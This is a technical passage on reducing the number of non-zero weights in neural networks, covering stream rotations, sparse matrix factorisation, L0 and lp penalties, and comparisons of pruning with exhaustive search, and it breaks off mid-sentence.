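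This conversion preserves the function but can raise the L0 norm. For example, in a stream with four coordinates, it changes a column (1, 0, 0, 0) of a writing matrix to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). But for a dense model, it allows a small exact saving. The converted stream never has a component along $\mathbf{1}$, so one can rotate that direction onto a single coordinate, which is then always zero, and delete that coordinate. GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 stream coordinates, and deleting one removes 110,592 of the 84.9 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices.

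### How many zeros an exact rotation can create

A rotation in $D$ dimensions has $D(D-1)/2$ free parameters (294,528 for GPT-2 Small), and we can always use them to make that many weights exactly zero. The LQ decomposition factors any reading matrix with at least $D$ rows as $W_{\text{in}} = LQ$, where $L$ is zero above its diagonal. Rotating the stream by this $Q$ turns $W_{\text{in}}$ into $L$.

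But 294,528 is only 0.35% of the weights in the blocks. Each further zero would add an equation with no free parameter left to satisfy it. Attention heads allow similar changes, since one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between a head's value and output matrices, or between its query and key matrices. By the same count, these changes could remove about another 1.4% of the weights. So unless the trained weights have some hidden structure, exact rewriting within the same architecture removes less than 2% of the weights.

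The methods below therefore accept some error. They first apply a rotation that makes many weights unimportant without changing the network's outputs, then delete those weights, which introduces the error.

### Why the hidden neurons stay where they are

The rotation works because nothing between writing to the stream and reading from it treats the coordinates separately. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its inputs and then rotating its outputs back can change the result. For example, two ReLU neurons that receive the inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (1.414, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

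Ning and Rangaraju (2025) explain in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* why rotating the input to the nonlinear function leaves an extra matrix in the network. One can always insert $R^\top R$ before the function and merge $R$ into the preceding weights, but $R^\top$ cannot pass through the function to merge with the next layer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LaRoSA* that gated MLPs, which many current models use, block a rotation in the same way because they multiply two hidden vectors coordinate by coordinate.

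Ning and Rangaraju instead change the network's design to suit the rotation. They start from radial activations, which rescale the hidden vector by a number that depends only on its length. These activations commute with every rotation and allow exact compression. If a layer has 10 inputs, its hidden vectors before the activation span at most 11 dimensions (one extra for the bias), and rescaling keeps them in that space. If the layer has 100 hidden units, one could rotate that space onto 11 coordinates and delete the other 89 without changing the function.

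The same property means that the extra width adds nothing to what the layer can compute. Ning and Rangaraju therefore split the hidden space into two parts, rescale each by an amount that depends on the lengths of both, and allow separate rotations in each part. They tested this on the image classifier VGG-16, using the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. When they removed the same fraction of every layer without retraining, the network tolerated the loss of about 70% of its weights with a rotation and about 30% without one. But before any pruning, the redesigned network was 4.52% less accurate than an ordinary ReLU version. They present the result as a proof of concept, and the method does not help with a model already trained with ordinary neurons.

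### Choosing the rotation

SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) deletes whole coordinates of the stream. It runs sample text through the model and computes $C$, the sum of $xx^\top$ over the stream vectors $x$. As in principal component analysis, the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions with the most activity. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that the eigenvectors become its coordinate axes, then removes the coordinates with the least activity, along with the matching columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ and rows of $W_{\text{out}}$. The resulting model is narrower, but its matrices are still dense.

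The best rotation differed from block to block. If block $\ell$ uses $Q_\ell$ and the next block uses $Q_{\ell+1}$, the stream needs an extra matrix $Q_{\ell+1}Q_\ell^\top$ between them. No existing weight matrix can absorb it, because the stream otherwise passes from block to block unchanged. Each change of rotation can therefore add as many as $D^2$ non-zero weights.

SliceGPT preserves activity, but the model's predictions may depend heavily on a direction with little activity. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* adds a matrix $H$ that estimates how strongly the predictions react to small disturbances in each direction. To remove a single direction $u$, the method minimises

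$$(u^\top C u)\,(u^\top H u),$$

so the best candidate combines low activity with little influence. For several directions at once, it minimises an upper bound on the corresponding error.

For a single linear map, the question of which coordinates to delete has an exact answer. Tang, Alistarh and Shen (2026), in *WUSPruner*, allow any invertible change of basis, which includes rotations. Collect the map's outputs on the sample text in a matrix $Y$, with singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ Keeping only $r$ coordinates gives outputs of rank at most $r$, and by a classical theorem no such matrix comes closer to $Y$ than a squared error of

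$$s_{r+1}^2 + s_{r+2}^2 + \cdots$$

Tang and colleagues construct a basis that reaches this bound, so deleting coordinates in the best basis is exactly as good as the best low-rank approximation. The theorem covers one map on fixed data, not a whole network, and it does not determine where to put individual zeros.

For individual zeros, researchers have trained the rotation instead. RotPruner, a 2025 method by Chen and Wang, learns rotations before pruning, though Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DenoiseRotator*, note that it came without a theoretical account of why this helps. Gu and colleagues start from a common estimate of how much a layer's output changes if one deletes a weight:

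$$S_{ij} = W_{ij}^2\,\|X_j\|^2,$$

where $\|X_j\|^2$ is the total squared size of input $j$ over the sample text. They divide the scores in each row or column by their sum to get proportions $p_{ij}$, and train the rotations to minimise the entropy $-\sum p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$, which is low when a few weights hold most of the importance. They apply one rotation to the stream and another to the value vectors inside attention.

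In the channel rotated by 45 degrees, with equally large inputs, each row has proportions (0.5, 0.5) and an entropy of 0.69. Rotating back gives (1, 0) and an entropy of 0, so the lowest entropy and the lowest L0 norm coincide here. In general, though, minimising entropy is a different problem from minimising the number of non-zero weights. The proportions (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have an entropy of 0.17, while (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.69 with half as many non-zero entries. Entropy suits pruning because deleting the three small weights does little damage.

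Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025), in *ProcrustesGPT*, look for a rotation that makes the weight matrices almost fit some compact form, such as a sum of Kronecker products (large matrices built from scaled copies of a small one). They alternate between finding the nearest matrices of that form for a fixed rotation and finding the rotation that brings the weights closest to those matrices. The second step is a classical problem with an exact solution.

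None of their compact forms is defined by a limit on the number of non-zero weights. But the scheme works for any form where the nearest matrix of that form is easy to find. For matrices with at most $K$ non-zero entries, this only requires keeping the $K$ entries with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. One could therefore use the same alternation to limit the L0 norm, although it might stop at a suboptimal solution.

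### How much rotation helps pruning

The usual measure of damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in nats. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Ashkboos and colleagues found that, without a rotation, deleting just a few of the smallest columns or rows pushed perplexity into the thousands. SliceGPT at its 25% setting raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight model, only from 3.32 to 4.60.

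Gu and colleagues give a more direct comparison, since they ran the same pruning methods with and without their rotations. Wanda deletes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and input size. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, which some graphics processors can exploit. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B, whose unpruned version has a perplexity of 6.14 and an average accuracy of 72.7% on five reasoning tests:

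| Pruning | Perplexity without rotation | Perplexity with rotation | Accuracy without rotation | Accuracy with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 9.86 | 7.82 | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 9.57 | 7.60 | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 25.19 | 11.41 | 51.0% | 64.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 17.67 | 10.01 | 56.0% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain came early in training. For SparseGPT at 50%, perplexity had fallen to 7.70 after 100 of the 2,000 steps, when the entropy was 13% below its starting value.

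However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the rotated model has extra weights. Gu and colleagues use a different stream rotation in each layer, which requires the extra matrices between layers and adds about 0.5 billion dense weights. The pruned layers of LLaMA-3-8B originally have about 7 billion weights. Pruning half of them leaves 3.5 billion, and the extra matrices raise the total to about 4 billion, so the reduction is about 42% rather than 50%.

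Rotations can also make pruning worse. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) found that pruning damaged LLaMA 3 8B more with rotations from QuaRot, a method for quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), than without them. QuaRot spreads unusually large values evenly over the coordinates, whereas pruning works better when values are uneven. The difference grew as more weights were removed, and it was larger for SparseGPT than for a method that removes whole blocks.

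Two other papers from 2026 report gains over different baselines. Tang and colleagues found that their method had higher average accuracy than a version of Wanda that deletes whole dimensions in the original basis, on models with 8 to 72 billion weights. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning* compares its method with SliceGPT, which also rotates. For Llama 3.2 3B at the 30% setting, its perplexity was 30.14, compared with 57.17 for SliceGPT and 11.76 for the unpruned model, so even the better rotation left considerable damage.

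### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, leave the stream as it is and replace individual weight matrices. They approximate a matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ and, unlike the rotation methods, put a cap on the L0 norm itself:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K.$$

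Here $h$ is an input to the matrix on sample text, written as a row vector, so $A$ acts first. The product adds a layer of linear units between $A$ and $B$. Each unit reads from a few inputs through a column of $A$ and writes to a few outputs through a row of $B$. The matrix of ones had an exact factorisation of this kind, but most matrices have no exact factorisation that is much sparser than the original.

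The problem is NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use a heuristic called Double Sparse Factorization, which Boža and Macko published in 2025 for compressing models. It sets a separate cap for each factor and improves $A$ and $B$ in turn. Each improvement repeats three steps:

1. Fit the factor to the desired outputs by least squares, ignoring the cap.
2. Make a second copy that keeps only the largest entries allowed by the cap.
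3. Record the difference between the two copies and use it to pull the next fit towards the sparse one.

For GPT-2, the solver starts with one factor as the identity and the other as a pruned version of $W$, so it begins with something close to ordinary pruning and improves on it. It alternates between the factors 40 times, then fixes the positions of the non-zero entries and refits the values in one factor.

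Yan and colleagues tested this mainly on the matrix through which the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small writes to the stream. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, and the factorisation uses 768 middle units. They write $s$ for the fractional reduction in the number of non-zero weights, so $s = 0.75$ means a quarter as many as in $W$. As a control, they used the singular value decomposition (SVD) to factorise $W$ exactly into dense factors.

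| Version of the matrix | Non-zero weights | Rise in the model's loss (nats) | Average connections per middle unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,359,296 | 0 | no middle units |
| Exact SVD | 2,949,120 | about 0.000002 | 3,840 |
| Sparse factors, $s = 0.5$ | 1,179,648 | 0.0009 | 1,536 |
| Sparse factors, $s = 0.75$ | 589,824 | 0.0083 | 768 |

The exact version therefore has more weights than the original, and both sparse versions are approximate. The loss can rise only slightly even when $AB$ is far from $W$. At $s = 0.75$ the difference between them is 41.5% of the size of $W$. When Yan and colleagues ignored the sample text and fitted the weights alone, they reduced this to 36.6%, but the loss rose more, because fitting to the text puts the errors in directions the model's activity rarely takes.

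### Circuits inside one matrix

The factorisation is meant to find circuits whose parts are the middle units. Yan and colleagues compared it with two trained alternatives, Transcoders and VPD. Transcoders are replacement networks with sparsely active features, while VPD splits the weights into components and learns which ones matter on each input. A poor replacement could have a deceptively small circuit, so on GPT-2 they compared versions whose losses differed by at most 0.001 nats. To reach comparable loss, the sparse factors at $s = 0.5$ needed 16,384 tokens of text, while the Transcoders used about 2 million and VPD about 4 million.

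They then ranked the units by their estimated contribution to the correct answer on four tasks, such as completing a range of years with a later year. They kept the top-ranked units, mean-ablated the others, and counted the kept units' non-zero connections. On all four tasks, the sparse factors needed fewer connections than the alternatives to reach the same level of sufficiency or necessity. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern for single matrices in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights, and in Qwen3.5-27B. The largest model is a weak test of fidelity because its loss fell slightly at both sparsity levels, which suggests that changing one matrix barely affects the average loss.

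The clearest figure comes from the task with years, using zero ablation, where preserving full performance took 12,303 connections with the sparse factors and 184,320 with a Transcoder. The two are not matched on loss, because the sparse factors were the $s = 0.75$ version, whose loss was about 0.008 nats higher than the Transcoder's. The 15-fold difference combines a factor of about five from sparser units and a factor of about three from needing fewer of them. A middle unit has 768 connections on average and a Transcoder feature here has 3,840, so the totals correspond to about 16 middle units and 48 Transcoder features.

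Comparing the sparse factors with exact dense factorisations shows how much of the advantage comes from sparsity. Yan and colleagues used the SVD and factorisations based on random rotations. Both reproduce the matrix almost perfectly but needed more connections than the sparse factors on every task, so splitting a matrix into units does not by itself produce the advantage. Part of the gap comes from counting connections, because every dense unit has 3,840 of them. By number of units, the sparse factors still did better in most cases, but the dense ones were competitive on one task and on the easier targets of another.

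These circuits are also much smaller than a full explanation of the behaviour would be, because they cover one matrix and leave the rest of the model dense and intact. When Yan and colleagues replaced both matrices of an MLP, the results were mixed, and a Transcoder was competitive on several measures. The units are not unique either, because a different text sample, starting point or value of $K$ can produce others. The evidence that people can interpret them is slight. A language model labelled six high-ranking units from a circuit covering all 12 layers for the task with years, based on the text that activated them most, and four of the labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements.

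### Replacing every matrix

Errors build up when many layers change at once. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, which cut their non-zero weights from 84.9 million to 26.8 million and left the model with a loss of 3.90 nats. They then fine-tuned the non-zero weights on 16.4 million tokens, keeping every zero in place, and the loss fell to 3.44.

This is about the same as the 3.45 of a model they trained from scratch with sparse weights, following Gao and colleagues. That model had the same number of non-zero weights but was trained on 2.9 billion tokens, while the factorisation and fine-tuning together used 20.6 million. But the 20.6 million excludes the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2, and the weight-sparse model had completed only 58% of its planned training.

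Fine-tuning lowers the sparse model's error in predicting text but does not keep its outputs close to those of the original GPT-2. Two models with similar loss can make different predictions, so the sparse model's circuits may differ from the original's.

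## Searching for the network with the fewest non-zero weights

Rotating or factorising a trained network starts from whatever weights ordinary training happened to produce. One can instead make sparsity part of the training goal, by adding a price $\lambda$ for every non-zero weight:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta\|_0 .$$

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of non-zero weights directly, because it relies on the slope of the objective with respect to each weight. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the L0 norm unchanged, so the penalty's slope there is zero. The count changes only when a weight reaches exactly zero, where it jumps by 1 and has no slope. Trying every mask is also impractical, since 100 weights already have about $10^{30}$ masks. *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets* (Barth and von Petersenn, 2025) points out that the problem is NP-hard,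 so practical methods replace the count with something that has a useful slope.

### Penalties on the size of the weights

Suppose a model has two identical input features, both equal to $x$, and should output $x$. Any two weights that add up to 1 will do, including (1, 0) and (½, ½). Which of them a penalty prefers depends on how it treats size:

| Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Sum of square roots | Non-zero weights |
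|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

The weight decay penalty, which adds up squares, is lower for the denser version. The L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values, is the same for both. The sum of square roots is lower for the sparser version, (1, 0). This sum is the $p = 1/2$ case of the $\ell^p$ penalty $\sum_j |\theta_j|^p$, which is lower for (1, 0) for every $p$ between 0 and 1. As $p$ approaches 0, the penalty approaches the number of non-zero weights.

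An L1 penalty produces zeros when the features differ. If the second feature were $2x$, the weights (0, ½) would have a smaller penalty than any other exact fit. But the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain non-zero. With a loss of $(w-1)^2$ and a penalty of $0.2|w|$, the best weight is 0.9 instead of 1.

Plain gradient descent on an L1 penalty also tends not to make weights exactly zero, as *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero by the same amount per step, so with steps of 0.01 a weight of 0.003 moves to −0.007 and then back to 0.003. The usual remedy is soft-thresholding, which moves each weight by the same amount but stops at zero.

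A different weakness of an $\ell^p$ penalty with $p$ below 1 is that training can get stuck. Suppose a third feature equals the sum of the first two, and that sum is the correct output. The weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both fit exactly, as do all the weights $(1-t,\,1-t,\,t)$ between them. Along this line the absolute values add up to $2-t$, so an L1 penalty falls steadily toward the single weight. With $p = 1/2$, the penalty is the sum of the square roots, which is 2 at the start and 1 at the end but rises to 2.24 at $t = 0.2$. Gradient descent starting from (1, 1, 0) would have to increase the penalty first, so it stays near two non-zero weights although one is enough.

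Barth and von Petersenn use a smoothed version of the count,

$$\|\theta\|_0 \approx \sum_j \big(1 - e^{-\beta|\theta_j|}\big).$$

With $\beta = 5$, the two settings in the table score 0.99 and 1.84, close to their true counts of 1 and 2. A larger $\beta$ gives a closer match but brings back the original difficulty. At $\beta = 100$, the slope at a weight of 0.5 is about $2 \times 10^{-20}$, too small to have any effect.

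### Gates that open and close at random

In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (2017), Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed setting weights to zero at random during training. They write each weight as a product $\theta_j = \tilde\theta_j z_j$, where the gate $z_j$ is 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of non-zero weights is then $\sum_j \pi_j$, which changes smoothly with the probabilities.

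Barth and von Petersenn prove that this reformulation does not change the minimum. An average over masks cannot be lower than the value for the best single mask, and setting each probability to 0 or 1 can reproduce any single mask.

The expected loss is harder to handle, because it averages over every possible mask and a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope. Louizos and colleagues therefore draw each gate from what they call the hard concrete distribution:

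1. Draw a random number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\log\alpha$ is a trainable number for each gate, and $\beta$ is fixed (this is a different $\beta$ from the one above).
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

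With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\log\alpha = 0$, the draws 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.5 and 1. About 17% of draws close the gate completely, 17% open it completely, and the rest leave it partly open. The partly open gates have a non-zero slope with respect to $\log\alpha$, so gradient descent can adjust $\log\alpha$. The probability that a gate is not closed has an exact formula, which replaces $\pi_j$ in the penalty.

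On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Louizos and colleagues started with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. Their method reduced these to 266 inputs and hidden layers of 88 and 33 units, leaving about a tenth of the original connections, with an error of 1.8%. But they used one gate per unit instead of one per weight, so they were searching for fewer units rather than fewer non-zero weights.

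Gates for single weights worked less reliably in larger models. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared these gates with simpler methods in over 4,000 experiments. On a transformer for translation, the gates were among the best methods at low and middle sparsity but did worse than deleting small weights at high sparsity. On the image classifier ResNet-50, hundreds of attempts all produced models that either kept all their weights or did little better than guessing.

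Gale and colleagues noticed that a gate that is often closed during training can still be open afterwards. Instead of using random draws, the finished network sets each gate to $1.2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha) - 0.1$, again limited to the range from 0 to 1. With the settings above, a gate that was closed in 60% of training draws ends up at about 0.04, so its weight is small but not zero. The penalty can therefore greatly underestimate the number of non-zero weights in the final network.

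More recent work keeps the gates but cuts down on the randomness. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), which models how materials respond to force, draws random gates only for the first training pass. Barth and von Petersenn avoid sampling altogether. They start from the fact that for a linear model with squared error, the average over all masks has an exact formula:

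$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y - \sum_j x_j w_j z_j\Big)^2 = \Big(y - \sum_j x_j w_j \pi_j\Big)^2 + \sum_j x_j^2 w_j^2\, \pi_j(1-\pi_j).$$

The last term is zero only when each gate that affects the output is certain to be open or certain to be closed. For example, if $x$, $w$ and $y$ are all 1 and the gate is open half the time, the squared error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. The formula gives the same value, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

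A deep network's loss does not have this form, so they give the network ordinary weights $\theta$ and use a squared penalty to enforce $\theta_j = w_j z_j$. The formula applies to this penalty. Training then alternates between lowering the objective and increasing the penalty for violating the requirement. This variant improved on its predecessors in their tests on image and text models but, like the other methods here, it finds only local minima.

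### Keeping only the largest weights

A cruder method fixes the number of non-zero weights, $K$, in advance. After every gradient step, it keeps the $K$ weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues train their weight-sparse transformers with a version of this method.

In the example with two identical features, take $K = 1$ and start from (0.6, 0.4). The rule cuts this to (0.6, 0). The next step raises both weights equally, the rule removes the second again, and the first grows to 1, giving the sparsest solution, (1, 0).

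The rule does worse on the example with three features. If the first weight starts largest, the rule keeps it at the first cut and it settles near 1, which leaves the second feature unaccounted for. Every gradient step then raises the third weight a little, but the rule resets it to zero before it can overtake the first. With small steps, training never selects the single weight that would fit exactly. Keeping more weights at first and lowering $K$ gradually gives such weights time to grow.

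Some special cases have guarantees. Nakhleh and Nowak cite a 2025 result by Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian data, a method of this kind recovers the sparsest solution with high probability. Nakhleh and Nowak's own theorem does not require Gaussian data, but it is about the minimum of a penalty rather than what an algorithm will find.

### What an $\ell^p$ penalty guarantees

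For networks with one hidden layer, even an L1 penalty limits the number of units needed. *Representation and Regression Problems in Neural Networks* (Liu and Zuazua, 2024) minimises the sum of the absolute output weights, and proves that with $N$ data points some minimum has at most $N$ active units. Each unit contributes a list of $N$ outputs, one per data point. Any $N+1$ of these lists are linearly dependent, so if more than $N$ units are active, their output weights can be shifted without changing the network's output at any data point. Shifting them in at least one of the two possible directions does not raise the penalty, and continuing in that direction eventually brings some output weight to zero. Repeating this leaves at most $N$ active units.

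Liu and Zuazua also give a procedure that cuts an ordinarily trained network down to at most $N$ active units, but the fewest possible may be much smaller. Minimising the sum of absolute values need not find the sparsest network, because a sparse network and a dense one can have the same sum, as (1, 0) and (½, ½) do.

Nakhleh and Nowak prove that an $\ell^p$ penalty with small enough $p$ breaks these ties correctly. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output,

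$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the input with an extra 1 at the end, so that $w_k$ includes the bias. The network must fit all $N$ data points exactly and have at least $N$ hidden units available. Among all such networks, they minimise

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i} |v_k w_{k,i}|^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1.$$

The penalty applies to products of incoming and outgoing weights because rescaling a ReLU unit changes the separate weights but not their product.

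The theorem is that every dataset has a threshold $p^* > 0$ such that, for any $p$ below it, every global minimum of the penalty has the fewest possible non-zero input weights and biases among its active units. This count excludes output weights, so it differs slightly from the L0 norm. For example, one active unit with four input weights ties with two active units with two each, although the networks have five and six non-zero weights in total, respectively.

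The proof reduces an infinite choice of networks to a finite one by grouping ReLU units according to which data points activate them. A fixed dataset allows only finitely many such patterns, at most 92 for ten points in the plane. For a given pattern, a unit's outputs on the data are linear in its weights, so we can merge two units with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight without changing the fit to the data or raising the penalty.

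The problem is then to choose a long list of numbers $z$ that satisfies linear equations (the network fits the data) and linear inequalities (each unit keeps its pattern). Nakhleh and Nowak replace the entries of $z$ by their absolute values and obtain a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. For $p$ between 0 and 1, the penalty is strictly concave on this polytope (it curves downwards like a dome), so its lowest points are at corners. The polytope has the same corners for every $p$.

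Let $r$ be the smallest non-zero coordinate of any corner and $R$ a limit on the size of all coordinates. If the $\ell^p$ minimum is $z$, and a sparsest solution $z^0$ has $m$ non-zero entries, then

$$\|z\|_0 \;\le\; \sum_{i} \left(\frac{|z_i|}{r}\right)^p \;\le\; \sum_{i} \left(\frac{|z^0_i|}{r}\right)^p \;\le\; m\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^p .$$

The first step holds because every non-zero $|z_i|$ is at least $r$, the second because $z$ has the lowest penalty, and the third because no entry exceeds $R$. If $p$ is small enough that the right-hand side is below $m+1$, then $\|z\|_0$ must equal $m$, because it is a whole number. With $m = 5$ and $R/r = 100$, any $p$ below about 0.04 is small enough, though larger values may also work.

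For networks with one input, Nakhleh and Nowak prove more. They penalise $|w_k v_k|^p$ for each unit, which is the change of slope at that unit's bend raised to the power $p$, and leave an added straight line unpenalised. One of their examples has six data points, which rise from 0 to a plateau at 1 and fall back:

$$(-2, 0),\ (-1, 0),\ (0, 1),\ (1, 1),\ (2, 0),\ (3, 0).$$

Joining the dots takes four ReLU units, each changing the slope by 1 or −1. But three units also fit, with a peak between the two middle points:

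$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

The absolute changes of slope add up to 4 in both versions, so an L1 penalty is the same for both. Their square roots add up to 4 for the first and 3.41 for the second. On this dataset, the three-unit function is the only global minimum for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

Training did not always find the three-unit solution. Nakhleh and Nowak trained networks with 80 hidden units on these six points for 100,000 passes through the data. They used a reweighted L1 penalty that pushes harder on smaller weights, to imitate an $\ell^p$ penalty. Training reached the three-unit solution with $p = 0.4$, but with $p = 0.7$ it ended with one small extra unit, although in theory the global minimum has none.

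The theorem also gives no practical way to choose $p$. Calculating the threshold from the proof would require listing the corners of the polytope, and their number can grow exponentially. Nakhleh and Nowak leave open whether the threshold can be calculated faster, and whether the theorem extends to deeper networks.

The theorem also concerns networks that fit the same data, which need not be equivalent to one another. For example, the two functions that fit the six points above differ by 0.5 halfway along the plateau.

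### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

Deep networks have no comparable theorem. People usually make them sparse by magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In gradual magnitude pruning, the fraction of deleted weights rises on a schedule during training. The version Gale and colleagues tested lets deleted weights return if later gradient steps make them large enough.

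Frankle and Carbin's 2018 lottery ticket method trains a dense network, deletes its smallest weights, resets the remaining weights to their values before training, and trains again. It repeats this until few enough weights are left. They hypothesized that a dense network contains a sparse subnetwork (the winning ticket) that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values. Gale and colleagues found that this hypothesis did not hold for their translation model and ResNet-50, where sparse networks retrained from the start did worse than networks pruned during training.

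These methods often remove most of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Nobody knows the minimum number of weights a large network needs, so it is unclear how many more the methods could have removed.

### Pruning against search on the Cubist Spiral

In *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, Zhang and Papyan (2024) designed a problem small enough to search for the network with the fewest non-zero weights. Their Cubist Spiral dataset has 50,000 points along two intertwined spirals with straight edges, and the network has to classify each point by spiral from its two coordinates. The networks have three hidden layers of ReLU units. Zhang and Papyan ran 485,838 experiments.

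The search has two phases. The first tries every combination of 1 to 16 units per hidden layer, with every connection present, and picks the network with the fewest weights that reaches the target accuracy. The hidden layers of this network had 3, 3 and 3 units for a target of 95%, and 7, 3 and 3 units for 99.5%. The second phase removes individual connections from that network and trains each candidate from random starting weights. It skips candidates that would leave a unit without connections and duplicates that differ only in the order of the units.

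Zhang and Papyan compared the search with nine pruning methods on networks of the same maximum width. Some of these methods prune before training, based on a quick estimate of which connections will matter. Another, RigL, starts sparse and moves its connections around during training. These are the smallest numbers of non-zero weights, including biases, that reached each accuracy:

| Approach | 95% accuracy | 99.5% accuracy |
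|---|---|---|
| Two-phase search | 30 | 45 |
| First phase only, with no connections removed | 37 | 61 |
| Pruning during or after training | 44 (lottery tickets) | 61 (gradual magnitude pruning) |
| Pruning before training | 51 (SynFlow) | 78 (Iter SNIP) |
| Moving connections during training | 52 (RigL) | 84 (RigL) |

The best pruning method needed 47% more weights than the search at 95% accuracy and 36% more at 99.5%. The second row follows from the layer sizes. Choosing narrow layers and keeping every connection beat all the pruning methods at 95% and tied with the best of them at 99.5%, so pruning struggled even to find the right number of units.

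The search trained tens of thousands of networks, so it used far more computation than any single pruning run. The comparison measures how far pruning is from what is possible, but the search is not a practical alternative to pruning.

### Disconnected paths

When Zhang and Papyan drew the pruned networks, they found many connections with no path to the output. For example, pruning may keep a connection into a hidden unit but delete every connection out of it, so the remaining connection adds to the L0 norm without affecting the output. One network, pruned with a method called ProsPr, had 59 non-zero weights but only 76.5% accuracy, and several units across all three hidden layers were on such disconnected paths.

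Such dead ends become more common in wider layers. Suppose 20 connections enter a layer and 20 leave it, all placed at random. If the layer has 16 units, about three quarters of the outgoing connections start from a unit that has an incoming connection. If it has 256 units, only about 1 in 13 do. Zhang and Papyan prove that for random masks with a fixed number of connections, the probability that no path runs through the network approaches 1 as the width grows.

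Real pruning methods do not choose connections at random, but most of them also did worse in wider networks, and all of them largely failed at a width of 256. Extra width does not remove any solutions, because a wide network contains every narrower one, but it gave the pruning methods more ways to make mistakes.

Disconnected paths explain only part of pruning's shortfall. Zhang and Papyan also gave the pruning methods the layer widths found by the search, and only two of 18,954 runs matched or beat the search. They then added the starting weights of the best 99.5% network, but pruning still did worse than a new search from the same starting weights.

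### Why 30 and 45 are upper bounds

A network that reaches 95% accuracy with 30 non-zero weights proves only that the minimum is at most 30, and Zhang and Papyan's results include sparser networks. One of the two successful pruning runs reached 95.14% with 29 weights, and the other reached 99.68% with 40. When they repeated the search using the starting weights of the best networks from the first search, they found a network with 26 weights that met the 95% target and one with 38 that met the 99.5% target.

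The search could miss sparser networks for several reasons. For 99.5%, the second phase tested only 63,208 of 266,004,066 candidate masks, or about 0.02%. For 95%, it tested all 25,992, but a mask can fail from one set of starting weights and succeed from another. The second phase also kept the layer sizes from the first, although a network with more units and fewer connections per unit might be sparser overall. Neither the search nor the pruning methods tried setting the bias of a connected unit to zero.

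The true minimum is therefore at most 26 non-zero weights for 95% accuracy and at most 38 for 99.5%, and the gap between pruning and the best possible network is at least as large as the table shows. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to larger models. Zhang and Papyan argue that methods that fail on a simple problem are unlikely to succeed on a harder one, but they acknowledge that the search takes too much compute to check this. They also searched for networks that are accurate on the spiral, not for networks equivalent to a given one.

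### Moving through weight settings of equal loss

Another way to avoid getting stuck is to start from a trained network and gradually change its weights, keeping the loss constant, until many are zero. This works only if such a path of constant loss exists and one can find it.

*The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2019) looked for low-loss paths between two sparse networks, one trained from scratch and one obtained by pruning. When the zero weights were kept at zero, the study found no path along which the loss fell steadily from the worse network to the better one. When all the weights could vary, it consistently found paths with much lower loss. Ways of getting from one sparse network to a better one may therefore have to pass through dense networks.

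The six-point example shows how this can happen. Let $f_4$ be the function that joins the dots with four units and $f_3$ the one with three. Every mixture

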